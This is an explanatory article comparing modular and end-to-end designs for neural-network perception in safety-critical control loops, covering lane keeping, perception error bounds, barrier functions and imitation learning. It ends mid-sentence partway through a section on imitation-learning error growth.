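# Deep perception in safety-critical control: modular and end-to-end designs compared

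## What changes when a camera joins the feedback loop

In a feedback loop, a controller measures a system, acts on it and then measures the result. Cruise control, autopilots and thermostats work this way. Deep perception uses a deep neural network to turn a camera image, or another rich sensor reading, into something a controller can use, such as the distance to the next car. Cars, drones, aircraft and robots increasingly use deep perception inside feedback loops. This makes safety harder to guarantee, because control engineers developed their guarantees for simple sensors with known errors, and nobody can specify the errors of an image-reading network in the same way. Engineers disagree about when to trust such a network inside a loop, and about whether to keep it in a separate module or merge it with the controller.

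### A car that keeps its lane

For a car that has to stay in its lane, the *state* is the short list of numbers that describe the car at one moment: its sideways distance from the lane centre, its heading, and its speed. A *disturbance* is anything other than the controller that moves the car, such as a gust of wind. The *sensor* measures part of the state, the *controller* computes a steering angle from the measurement, and the *actuator*, here the steering motor, turns the wheels. The cycle then repeats. The loop is *closed* because each action changes what the sensor measures next.

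Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, wrote out such a loop in full for a simulated electric vehicle. A camera takes a picture of the road. LaneNet, a neural network for lane detection, marks the pixels that belong to lane lines, and ordinary software fits curves to them and converts the curves to a view from above. Out come two numbers, the distance *d* from the lane centre and the difference *ψ* between the car's heading and the lane's. The controller then applies a standard steering rule:

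δ = ψ + arctan(K·d / v)

Here δ is the steering angle, v is the speed and K is a constant that sets how sharply the car steers back. A cap keeps δ within the steering's limits. The loop fails if the car strays more than 2.0 metres from the centre line. The rule needs *d* and *ψ*, not images, and it works if those two values are right.

Lane centring is an everyday technology. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) describes typical products as a sequence of three modules: lane detection, lateral control and actuation. Research also continues, and the controller in *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) steers a simulated car round fast, tight bends using only visual information.

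### A sensor with a datasheet and a sensor without one

A wheel-speed sensor comes with a specification. The datasheet for Infineon's *TLE5046SiC-PWM2* lists a jitter (scatter in the timing of its pulses) of 0.02%, a working range of −40 °C to 190 °C at the chip, and robustness against outside magnetic fields of up to 2 millitesla. It also gives a rating under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, whose levels run from A to D (the strictest). Infineon offers a newer model for requirements up to level D. Such claims are simple to check in principle. Pavlov and Burdette, of the sensor maker Allegro MicroSystems, define accuracy as how closely a measurement matches the correct value. For example, if a signal repeats a thousand times a second, a mean measured period of one millisecond counts as good.

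Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) point out in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* that neither LaneNet nor the object detector YOLO has an error specification, and that light and weather affect the output of both in complicated ways. In the driving simulator CARLA, they tested a car that had to keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead, using three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather. When the simulator supplied the true state, all 54 runs ended safely. When the two networks supplied the state, only the 9 runs under clear sky did. The experimenters had chosen the other five kinds of weather for being extreme. Both sets of runs used the same car and controllers, and differed only in the source of the state information.

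### The learned sensor as an equation

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, give a compact way to write the problem down. The car's motion from one time step *k* to the next is

x₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Ax₍ₖ₎ + Bu₍ₖ₎ + Hw₍ₖ₎

where *x* is the state, *u* the control input (steering) and *w* the disturbance. The matrices A, B and H are tables of known numbers that describe how each of these feeds into the next state. The camera produces an image z = q(x). The function *q* stands for everything that lies between the car's position and the pixels: the road, the light, the lens. Nobody has a formula for it. In the CARLA experiments of this work an image has 800 × 600 pixels, so *q* turns a handful of numbers into 480,000 coloured dots.

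The perception map *p* is the trained network, and it runs the other way, from image back to state:

y = p(z) = Cx + e

In the equation *y* = *Cx* + *e*, *y* is the measurement that reaches the controller, *Cx* is the true value of whatever the network is supposed to estimate, and *e* is the perception error. If the state *x* lists offset, heading and speed in that order, then C = [1 0 0] picks out the offset. The equation always holds because *e* is defined as the difference between *y* and *Cx*. It treats the camera and network as one "virtual sensor" of the kind that control theory already handles, so the analysis depends on what can be established about *e*.

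### Why the error is not ordinary noise

Textbook sensor noise is random, has the same spread everywhere, and is independent from one reading to the next. Averaging reduces it. If single readings are off by about 0.2 metres, the mean of 25 is off by about 0.04 metres. Much of standard practice relies on this, including the Kalman filter, which merges successive measurements into one estimate.

Perception error breaks the pattern because it depends on the state. If z = q(x), then e = p(q(x)) − Cx, which is a function of the car's position. Hsieh and colleagues found that LaneNet's average error varied between parts of the lane. For a second system, a robot that drives between rows of corn, they limited the heading to 30 degrees because beyond that the network becomes highly inaccurate and the robot may never recover.

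The error can also last across many frames. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception components, contrasts rain, which can disturb each frame separately, with the reflective surface of an oncoming car, which spoils every frame in which that car appears. Averaging 25 frames that contain the same mistake does not remove it. In the simulated car-following tests of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than how often the car ahead was detected. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further.

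Worst of all, the loop can amplify the error, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let *d* be the car's true offset from the centre in metres, positive to the right, and let *y* be the network's estimate of it. The controller removes half of the estimated offset at each step, so the next offset is *d* − 0.5*y*. The car starts in the centre, but the network places it 0.2 metres to the left, an error of −0.2. The table shows how the true offset changes under three errors that all start at this value.

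| Step | Error alternates between −0.2 and +0.2 | Error stays at −0.2 | Error grows with offset: −(0.2 + 2d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 4 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The alternating error nearly cancels out. The constant error pushes the car towards an offset of 0.2 metres, where it settles. In the last column, the controller responds correctly to each estimate it receives, but each correction makes the next estimate worse. The first correction moves the car 0.10 metres to the right, where the error has grown to −0.40 and the estimate is −0.30, so the controller steers right again, by 0.15. At an offset of 0.25 the estimate is −0.45, and at 0.48 it is about −0.68.

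*LSM* (2024), a safety metric for lane detection, bases the tolerable sideways error on the widths of the lane and the vehicle. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.8 metres on each side, so in the last column it touches the line at step four. A bench test with the car parked in the middle of the lane would have measured an error of 0.2 metres in all three cases.

Errors with the wrong sign are plausible. Sato and Chen describe a detector that misses the left line of the car's own lane but finds the left line of the next lane over. The steering module treats that line as the car's own, and the car drifts left. The runaway has also occurred in simulation. Dean and colleagues trained a network on about 30,000 images taken around one fixed route in the CARLA simulator and connected it to two standard controllers that do not account for the dependence of *e* on the state.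 Those controllers drove the vehicle away from the places the training images covered, and perception failed. A controller designed to limit its own sensitivity to *e* stayed close to the route.

A good score on stored images is therefore a poor guide to how well a car will drive. The usual accuracy score for lane detectors is the share of points that fall within 20 pixels of the true line, whether those points are near or far, in the car's own lane or a neighbouring one. Sato and Chen compared this score with a closed-loop measure, in which each new camera frame depends on the steering that earlier detections caused. They report correlations of −0.55 or below between the standard scores and the closed-loop one across four major types of detector. They conclude that some recent gains on the standard scores may have made driving worse.

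### Three meanings of "trusted"

When engineers call a camera-driven loop trustworthy, they may be claiming any of three things, and it pays to ask which.

A safety guarantee may mean that the car stays safe in every case that satisfies certain stated assumptions. Dean and colleagues prove such a guarantee, assuming that the car's dynamics are known and linear, that the perception error grows no faster than a certain rate around the training data, and that the planned route stays near those data. The guarantee covers even the worst case, but only when these assumptions hold, and the rate is itself estimated from samples.

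A claim that the car is safe may mean that it is safe with a stated probability. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model missed detections as a process that switches on and off at random, add Gaussian noise, and prove that the average squared deviation from the target stays below some bound M in the long run. A standard inequality then shows that the probability of a deviation larger than *a* at any given moment is at most M/a². With M = 0.04 square metres and the 0.8 metres of room given above, that is about 6%. This figure applies to a single moment rather than a whole journey, and a probability means little unless the event it refers to is specified. The result also depends on the error model. In *VIGOR-MPC*, Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues (2026) hold that the distributions of perception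 errors are generally unknown and change over time. If so, the switching rates and noise levels that such a proof assumes are doubtful.

A claim that the car is safe may also mean only that it has been safe so far in tests. The nine clear-sky runs in the experiment of Miao and colleagues are evidence of this kind. Test percentages are too, even when they look like probabilities. Hsieh and colleagues measured how often LaneNet's output fell inside a range they had proved safe, but warned against reading that percentage as the probability that the system is safe. They had drawn their test positions evenly across the lane, and a car in real driving is not equally likely to be at each position.

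Miao and colleagues prove that their method for correcting perception errors keeps the car safe as long as the true state always lies within a set of candidates computed from the network's output. On test data, the true state was in that set 91.2% of the time. Of 45 runs that were unsafe without the correction, the method made 33 safe. In the other 12, the car still crashed or left its lane. The researchers traced these failures to violations of the condition, which is consistent with the theorem.

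### From separate modules to a single network

Designers can respond to this by changing the network, the controller or the boundary between them. A *modular pipeline* makes the boundary explicit. Its perception module passes *d* and *ψ*, perhaps with error bounds, to a separate controller that computes the steering. An *end-to-end controller* is one learned system that maps pixels to a steering angle or a planned path. It need not contain any *y*, so there may be no perception error to bound, and a misread image may show up only as bad steering.

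*Jointly trained modules* lie between the two. They keep readable intermediate outputs, such as lane position, but every part is trained on the final driving result. The pixel score shows why this might be useful. Lane points close to the car matter more for steering than distant ones, as Sato and Chen point out, and a detector trained on the steering result can learn that difference. Other designs also fall in between, and Trisovic and colleagues order designs by how much classical control structure remains between camera and action. In their own design, a network adjusts the objective of a controller that plans a short way ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. Any of these designs can also include an independent *safety check*, a small component that blocks or replaces dangerous commands.

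We can compare the designs by four standards. Verifiability is how far anyone can show before use that the system is safe, in one of the three senses above. Performance is how well it does the task, including how fast it reacts. Adaptability is how well it copes with conditions that differ from its training conditions. Use of prior knowledge is how easily designers can build in what they already know, such as physics, maps and traffic rules.

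Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked where on this range a given system should sit, in a project funded by the US National Science Foundation from 2020 to 2024. Their poster, *Robust Learning for Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Matni, Pappas and Daniilidis, 2024), gives the following comparison. They use "co-design" to mean developing the modules together and optimising them jointly.

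| Design | Claimed strengths | Claimed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | "Easily" verified and validated; easier to build in prior knowledge; "better engineering" | Rigid interfaces; limited end-to-end optimisation |
| End-to-end | High performance through end-to-end optimisation; adaptable | Opaque and hard to troubleshoot; no safety guarantees; harder to build in prior knowledge |
| Co-design | Rich interfaces; robustness from intermediate representations; end-to-end optimisation | None listed |

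The poster gives no measurements to support these claims. The empty cell is for the approach that the project was proposing, which is reason enough to look for weaknesses there. The poster itself puts "easily" in quotation marks, and that caution is justified. According to *VISION-SLS* (2026), classical model-based methods offer guarantees mainly for linear systems with few dimensions, or else rely on treating estimation and control as separate problems. A car with a camera doesn't fit either case well.

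The poster lists end-to-end systems as adaptable, but Trisovic and colleagues write that such systems tend to generalise poorly to unseen layouts and need retraining when conditions shift. They also find classical modular controllers too rigid for noisy or incomplete perception, and they too offer a hybrid.

The right balance between speed and robustness may depend on the application. Matni compares two cases in the project's abstract: a bomb-disposal rover in an unfamiliar cave, whose designer will give up speed for robustness, and a racing drone, whose designer may well give up robustness for a faster lap. A car in traffic needs a good deal of both, since reacting too slowly to a real obstacle is no safer than braking for a shadow.

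## The case for modules that pass on their uncertainty

Engineers who favour separate modules want to limit what the machine has to learn. They already have good equations for how a car or a drone moves, so they train a network only to estimate position from images, a step for which they have no equations. Then they measure how wrong the network can be and design a controller that stays safe despite errors of that size. This requires a bound on the error, not just an average. As Dean (2021) explains in *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems*, a lane detector that works well on average may still misclassify one image and cause a crash.

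### Acting as if the estimate were true

The usual practice leaves that bound out. A Kalman filter or similar estimator estimates the state, and the controller acts on the estimate as if it were exact. Control engineers call this *certainty equivalence*. Its best-known form is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which assumes that the system follows linear equations, the penalty for a deviation grows with its square, and the noise follows a bell curve. Under those assumptions, LQG has the lowest average penalty of any controller. According to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*, engineers used it in the space programme and in aircraft design, where good models are often available.

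A controller with the lowest average cost is not guaranteed to tolerate any error in its model. Engineers measure that tolerance as a *stability margin*, such as how far the loop's strength can move from its design value before the system stops settling. The margin is generous if the controller receives the exact state. Bernhardsson and Åström give it as any strength from half the design value upwards.

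John Doyle asked whether any such margin survives once a Kalman filter supplies the state. The whole abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reads "There are none." His proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one input and one measurement. Let *m* be the true strength of the actuator divided by the strength that the designer assumed. The loop can be stable only if

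m < 1 + 1/(ab), where a = 2 + √(4 + q) and b = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight the designer puts on small deviations, and σ is the intensity of the disturbances. If both are 60, then a and b are both 10, and an actuator just over 1% stronger than assumed makes the loop unstable. Larger values of q and σ shrink the margin towards zero.

Doyle varied the actuator gain, but the result also applies to the sensor. In a loop with one input and one measurement, a scale error has the same effect on stability wherever it enters, so a network that reads every distance 2% too long does the same harm as a motor that is 2% too strong. Not every LQG loop is fragile, and Doyle advised testing the margin of each design. That is easy enough when the datasheet gives the sensor's scale error, but with a camera, someone first has to find out how the error varies with the state.

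### Two bounds that close a circle

Dean and colleagues begin at the positions where the training images were taken. The true state is on record there, so anyone can compute the network's error. Call the largest of these errors R₀. Away from the training positions the error may grow, and the researchers assume that it grows by at most S metres per metre of distance, out to some radius r:

error ≤ R₀ + S × (distance from the nearest training position)

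A second inequality runs in the opposite direction. Even with perfect perception, the car would stray from the training positions by some distance D, the *nominal deviation*, because the wind blows or because the new route differs a little from the old one. Perception errors push it further. Let G be the gain of the loop from perception error to state, meaning the largest deviation that any sequence of errors of up to one metre can cause. Then

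deviation ≤ D + G × (largest error)

So distance from the data causes error, and error causes distance from the data. To see where this ends, write E for the largest error and put the second inequality into the first:

E ≤ R₀ + S(D + G·E)

Collecting the terms in E on the left gives E(1 − S·G) ≤ S·D + R₀. If S·G is below 1, division gives the bound on the error, and the second inequality then gives the bound on the deviation:

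E ≤ (S·D + R₀) / (1 − S·G)

deviation ≤ (D + G·R₀) / (1 − S·G)

The product S·G is the factor by which an error can grow on one trip round the loop. Below 1, the successive contributions shrink and their sum is finite. (The 2019 text prints the numerator of the error bound as D + R₀, without the S, but the steps of its own proof lead to S·D + R₀. The slip matters most when S is above 1, because the printed formula then understates the error.)

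One more condition applies. The assumption about S holds only within the radius r, so the deviation must not exceed r either. Both requirements fit into one line:

G·(S + R₀/r) + D/r ≤ 1

The proof that the car stays within r can assume that it does without being circular, because the car's position at any moment depends only on earlier errors. If those errors were within their bound, the car is now within r, so the present error is within its bound too, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

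The table shows the effect of the gain when S = 0.5, D = 0.2 m, R₀ = 0.05 m and r = 1 m, all values invented for illustration.

| Gain G | S·G | Bound on error | Bound on deviation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 m | 0.50 m | Holds |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 m | 1.10 m | Fails, because 1.10 m is outside the radius |
| 2 | 1 | None | None | Fails, because the errors need not shrink |

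In the lane-keeping example with the three kinds of error, the controller removed half of the estimated offset at each step. A constant error of 0.2 metres moved the car 0.2 metres, so the gain was 1. In the column where the car's offset kept growing, the error grew by two metres per metre of offset, so S·G was 2.

A controller with a gain of 2 overcorrects, removing four thirds of the estimated offset at each step. Suppose the network overstates every offset by half, so that S = 0.5. If a car is 0.3 metres to the right of centre, the network estimates 0.45 metres and the controller moves the car 0.60 metres, leaving it 0.3 metres to the left. The next correction sends it back. The swings never die down, and a gust can make them wider.

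### Designing the gain, and measuring the slope

In ordinary controller design, G follows from the choice of controller. Dean and colleagues make G a design variable by using *system level synthesis*, in which the designer chooses how the closed loop should respond to disturbances and perception errors, then derives the controller from those responses. A computer can then search for the best controller among those that satisfy the one-line condition.

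The condition sets a total of 1 to be shared between two sources of error. The term D/r covers imperfect tracking and routes that depart from the training data, and the rest is left for perception errors. A better network, with smaller S and R₀, leaves room for a more ambitious route or a more responsive controller. But the car's dynamics link the two shares, so a controller that reacts less to perception errors generally tracks its route less closely. There is also a limit to how far a gentler controller can reduce the effect of perception errors. In the lane example, a controller that removes only a tenth of the estimated offset still has a gain of 1, because the car drifts to the same wrong place, only more slowly.

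The slope S has to come from data. Dean and colleagues propose a second round of collection, with dense samples around each training position. For each sample they divide the change in error by the distance, and they keep the largest result. The true maximum may fall between samples, so they add a margin. Suppose that the steepest slope seen is 0.4, that no point is more than 0.05 metres from a sample, and that the true steepest slope occurs at least 0.5 metres from the training position. If the error can change between neighbouring points by at most 0.6 metres per metre, the bound is

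S ≤ 0.4 × (1 + 0.05/0.5) + 0.6 × (0.05/0.5) = 0.50

That gives the value of S used in the table. The weak point is the 0.6, a limit on how abruptly the error can change, because it does not come from the samples. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the network and the scenery as well as on measurements.

### Circles, roads and a deliberately bad sensor

Dean and colleagues tested their controllers on synthetic 64 × 64 pixel images of a blurry white circle on a black background, and on views from a car's dashboard in the CARLA simulator. In both cases the moving object had very simple dynamics, like a puck on ice, and the controller set its acceleration to make it follow a fixed, repeating route.

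A linear formula was enough to locate the circle. The CARLA experiments used two separate perception maps, the small convolutional network already described and a visual odometry method that compares each new image with about 200 stored images from known positions. With all three maps, the error rose with distance from the nearest training point, and the rise was bounded, as the theory assumes.

The two standard controllers that strayed from the training images were an LQG design and an ℒ₁ design, which minimises the largest deviation that bounded noise can cause. The researchers compared them over 200 simulated runs with robust controllers designed under the one-line condition. The ℒ₁ design failed even though it is a worst-case method. It allows for the worst sequence of errors up to a fixed size, but not for errors that grow as the vehicle strays.

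Visual odometry was a harder test of the theory because its error can jump when it fails to match an image. The robust controller still remained safe, and the researchers suggest that it avoided the places where such failures would occur. The results are good evidence for the mechanism, but because all the tests were simulated on fixed routes, they provide little evidence about how a car would perform in traffic.

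Worst-case methods have a reputation for excessive caution, but a cleverer proof would not always allow a higher gain. Dean and colleagues show this with an object that glides without friction, under an LQG controller whose gain from perception error to state is G. They construct a sensor whose readings of position and velocity are both too low by 1/G times the true position. The slope S of this error is exactly 1/G, so S·G = 1, and the object no longer settles at its target. For this system, no looser limit on G would be safe against every error of slope S.

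The example doesn't prove that every network with S·G above 1 is dangerous, because the researchers designed its error to do harm. In the lane example, a network that reports three times the true offset has an error slope of 2, the same as in the runaway, but the car still approaches the centre within a few steps. A controller that removes half of the reported offset moves the car by one and a half times its true offset, which leaves it half as far from the centre, on the other side. The condition uses the size of the error and ignores its direction, so it rules out some loops that would behave well.

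### A safety margin set by the error

These bounds are for linear motion along a route. Many machines move in nonlinear ways, and often the aim is only to keep out of certain states, such as a fall or a collision. Engineers can describe such an aim with a function h of the state that is positive where the system is safe and zero at the edge. A *control barrier function* is an h for which some command always satisfies

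rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of h may fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero, so it never crosses. In practice a small program takes the command that an ordinary controller proposes and replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the inequality.

All this presumes the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace it with the estimate and tighten the inequality to pay for the error:

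rate of change of h − ε·(a + b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h)

Here ε is the bound on the perception error and ‖u‖ is the size of the command. The constants a and b limit how much the terms of the original inequality can differ between neighbouring states. A command that passes the tightened test at the estimated state passes the original test at every state within ε of it. The term b‖u‖ penalises strong commands, whose effects are hard to predict when the state is uncertain.

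In an example with invented numbers, a car must stop two metres short of a wall, and its controller sets the speed directly. Here h is the distance to the wall minus 2, and α(h) = 0.5h. At an estimated distance of 12 metres, the original inequality allows a speed of 5 metres per second. If the estimate may be wrong by a metre, the tightened inequality allows 4.5 metres per second, which is the correct limit for a car that is actually 11 metres away.

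The calculation can also be done in reverse to find, for each state, the largest perception error at which a safe command is still guaranteed to exist. The controller's designer can therefore give the people training the network a specification in advance, which may be the best argument for an explicit interface. The 2020 paper turns this specification into a rule for collecting data, with more images where the tolerable error is small.

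The researchers tried the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance, with limits on its tilt and on how fast the tilt changes. First they shifted every tilt reading by a constant 0.2. Then they estimated position and tilt from a virtual camera, using a regression model fitted to 800 labelled images. In both tests the robot left the safe region with the ordinary barrier function and stayed inside with the tightened one, which was set for errors of up to 0.2. The largest error during the successful camera run was 0.201, just above that limit, so the run does not quite meet the theorem's condition. Taylor's *Robust Perception-Based Control* lists a 2021 follow-up in which Cosner and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a physical Segway with an onboard stereo camera.

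If ε is too large, the tightened test may rule out every command. Engineers often deal with this by penalizing violations of the inequality instead of forbidding them, which removes the strict guarantee. The 2020 theory also assumes that a single measurement determines the whole state. A photograph shows where a car is but not how fast it is going, and the researchers left such cases to future work.

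### When the network outputs a category

Some perception modules output a category, such as "on a collision course", so their error can't be measured as a distance. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) handle this case with a method called DeepDECS. In one example, a mobile robot travels between waypoints while another object moves nearby. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait or go. The robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of finishing without a collision, and should finish quickly.

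DeepDECS sends the controller the network's answer and the result of a check on that answer. One check is whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 80%. Another is whether a small change to the input could alter the answer. Calinescu and colleagues ran the network on 49,000 test cases and counted its mistakes separately for answers that passed the confidence check and those that failed. The last row of the table follows from their counts.

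| | Passed the check | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 28,843 | 20,157 |
| Collision courses recognised | 93% | 89% |
| Safe courses recognised | 95% | 50% |
| Collision warnings that were correct | 65% | 25% |

Three out of four warnings that failed the check were false. A controller that doesn't get the check result has to treat all warnings alike, so it will either wait too often or take needless risks.

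The error rates then go into a Markov chain, a model that lists the situations the robot can be in and the probabilities of moving from one to another. A search program tries different waiting probabilities for each combination of answer and check, discards those that miss the 0.9 requirement, and keeps those that offer the best trade-offs between safety and time. The researchers applied the same method to a system that alerts inattentive drivers in partly automated cars, with limits on risk and nuisance over a 45-minute trip.

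The comparison controllers were designed as if the network were always right, which is certainty equivalence again. Their actual results differed considerably from the predicted ones, and none of the designs for the driver system met both limits even in the predicted results. Adding one check brought the results closer to what perfect perception would allow, and adding a second helped only slightly.

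The guarantee is a probability, and it holds only if the test cases represent the conditions of use. As an example of a mismatch, Calinescu and colleagues describe an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in snow. Their model also treats errors as independent each time the robot looks again. If a mistake persists between looks, for example because of a reflection, waiting and retrying helps less than the model predicts. Neither of their networks used camera images. The robot's network took five numbers describing the other object's position and motion, and the driver system's took body measurements, survey data and readings from the car. Passing on a check result should also work with cameras, but these experiments did not test that.

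### Where the assumptions strain

The 2019 guarantee requires the designer to know the dynamics. This is its easiest assumption to accept, since engineers understand how a car moves far better than how an image forms. It still excludes many cases, such as ice on the road or a trailer of unknown weight. Dean's thesis also studies systems whose dynamics have to be learned, but it assumes that their controllers observe the state exactly. The thesis therefore treats unknown dynamics and imperfect perception separately, although a car on an icy road at night faces both.

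The assumption of smooth errors is harder to defend. The detector described earlier misses the left line of its own lane and finds the left line of the next one. In lanes 3.5 metres wide, that mistake shifts the estimated lane centre by 1.75 metres. If it happens half a metre from the nearest training position, S is already at least 3.5, and no controller with a gain of 1 can satisfy the condition. The success with visual odometry suggests that a cautious controller can sometimes avoid places where such errors occur. On a public road, though, a worn line or a low sun may appear on the planned route.

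Weather raises a related problem. The basic theory assumes that each state produces exactly one image, so a given spot on the road must look the same at noon and at dusk. Dean and colleagues expect many of their results to extend to disturbances that change the network's output by a limited amount, such as random pixel noise and small obstructions, but fog that hides the lane lines is not that kind of disturbance.

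The system must also stay close to its training data, and the theorem's robust controller helps by keeping the vehicle near places it has visited before. Collecting more data is another way to meet this requirement. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2021) proves that, for one family of regression methods, sufficiently dense samples bound the error everywhere in the sampled region. The controller can then act on the estimate as if it were true, and its performance approaches the optimum as the data grow. However, the number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of state variables.

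Changing the controller can also make the data less representative. If engineers collect images while one controller drives and then use them to design another, the new controller will visit different places and see different images. Dean and colleagues point out that statistical guarantees have to account for this shift, and that their method needs worst-case bounds, which are hard to estimate from samples. Conformal prediction avoids the assumed slope by using held-out data to set bounds that hold with a chosen probability. High reliability still takes many samples to demonstrate. The researchers note that, for one common measure of rare, severe errors, a 99.999% guarantee takes billions.

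## The case for learning from pixels to action

A bound on perception error is useful only if the network estimates the right quantity. In a modular pipeline, an engineer chooses that quantity in advance, such as lane offset, distance to the next car, or a yes-or-no collision warning. Engineers who favour end-to-end controllers think people choose badly, and would rather train one network from camera to steering and judge it only by how it drives.

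### What an interface leaves out

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, complained in the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that modules have "leaky abstractions". In his example, a car has one rule to stay out of the oncoming lane and another to avoid puddles. When a puddle fills the car's own lane, the right choice depends on whether a car is coming and whether the camera could have seen one. A list of detected objects does not include the fact that a van is blocking the view unless somebody added it. Rules multiply quickly, since ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations.

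He also showed a Tesla waiting for chickens to cross a road, and another backing up and steering round geese that were standing still. The birds' leg movements showed whether they were crossing or staying put. He said a team building a modular system would need a "chicken leg detector" to tell the difference.

The puddle example is a better argument against hand-written rules than against modules, because an interface can include a map of what the camera cannot see, and a learned planner can use it. Elluswamy's deeper claim is that there will always be more information to add to the interface. Calinescu and colleagues' waypoint robot is weak evidence against that, since adding one signal recovered much of the loss and adding a second helped little. But that robot had to avoid only one moving object, and a city street has many more.

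### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose a street scene contains 20 objects and two detectors each find 19. One misses a pedestrian stepping out in front of the car, and the other misses a parked car 80 metres away. Both find 95% of the objects, so a metric that only counts objects scores them equally.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring perception errors by how much they change a car's plan. They trained a planning network on recorded traffic to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds. They then ran it with the true objects and again with the detected ones, and used the difference between the two predictions as the score. Missing a parked car might barely change the plan, while missing a pedestrian might change it a lot. When the researchers generated scenes in which their score and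 the standard ones gave conflicting results, people agreed with theirs 79% of the time. One drawback, noted in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that the score doesn't express the effect of a single error in physical terms, such as how hard the car would have to brake.

The mismatch can be large. In one scenario from *EPSM* (2025), a detector misses a car approaching from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while a score designed to measure safety drops from 0.74 to 0.04 within 28 frames. The example is hand-picked, though, and *EPSM* reports that the two kinds of score agree in most scenarios.

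This matters less for choosing a detector than the examples suggest, according to Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They tested 16 laser-based detectors in the same simulated car. Average precision, the standard accuracy score, had a correlation of 0.81 with overall driving quality and 0.90 with the number of collisions (ignoring signs). Two planner-based scores, simpler than the one Philion and colleagues proposed, did worse. The car generally drove better with more accurate detectors, whereas Sato and Chen found the reverse for lane detection. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation with collisions to about 0.96. That supports the complaint about counting all objects alike, but a modular team could easily make the same change.

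End-to-end training finds such weights without anyone choosing them. Let L be the driving loss, u the command, s the network's internal signals and θ its adjustable weights in the early, image-reading layers. By the chain rule,

dL/dθ = (dL/du) · (du/ds) · (ds/dθ)

Training changes θ in proportion to this product. If the distant parked car has no effect on the command, the middle factor is zero for the signals that represent it, so training does not improve the network's perception of it. The approach therefore depends on whether L measures good driving.

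### Copying a driver

The simplest choice of L is the difference from a human driver's actions. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau used a small network called ALVINN to steer a car on public roads. A radio-controlled car called DAVE followed in 2004 and drove about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. The modern work starts with DAVE's successor at NVIDIA, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). Bojarski and colleagues built it to avoid both human-chosen features, such as lane markings, and the "if, then, else" rules based on them.

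They recorded about 72 hours of driving, with each image zᵢ paired with the driver's steering uᵢ. They wrote steering as 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres, so a straight road gives 0 and a 50-metre bend gives 0.02. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, took ten images a second, and included extra curves so that the network would not simply learn to go straight. Then they adjusted the network f to minimise

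L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ (f(zᵢ; θ) − uᵢ)²

where N is the number of images. This is *imitation learning*, in its plainest form also known as *behaviour cloning*. The network had only 250,000 weights. Nobody had labelled any roads, yet its first layers came to respond to the road's edges, because edges help to predict steering.

On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. In simulated tests, the researchers counted each human intervention as six seconds of human control. By that measure, 98% means one intervention every five minutes, which was impressive for 72 hours of data but far too frequent for a car without a driver.

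The imitation loss also has a mismatch, because it averages over images and almost none of them show someone stepping into the road. A network that ignores pedestrians may be penalized on only a handful of images out of millions. Tesla addresses this by choosing its training data. Elluswamy says the fleet could produce 500 years of driving a day, most of it dull, from which his team picks out rare events such as a crossing fire engine. The argument that a single system improves with data is strongest here, since every rare event the fleet meets can become training material. Still, people are deciding what matters, now by selecting the data instead of designing the interface.

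More data doesn't automatically reveal why the driver braked. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input from eight cameras amounts to about two billion tokens (small units of data), from which the network must produce two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. Many patterns in those tokens will predict braking without being the reason for it, and he considers this one of the main difficulties of the approach.

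### Why small errors grow

Drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of off-centre driving. If a network trained on these recordings lets the car drift off-centre, its steering errors can grow, as the perception errors did in the earlier lane example. Unlike in that example, there is no separate position estimate to check.

Ross and Bagnell put a number on the problem, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it. Let ε be the probability that the network picks a different action from the expert in situations the expert visits. Let J be the total cost of a drive of T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Then

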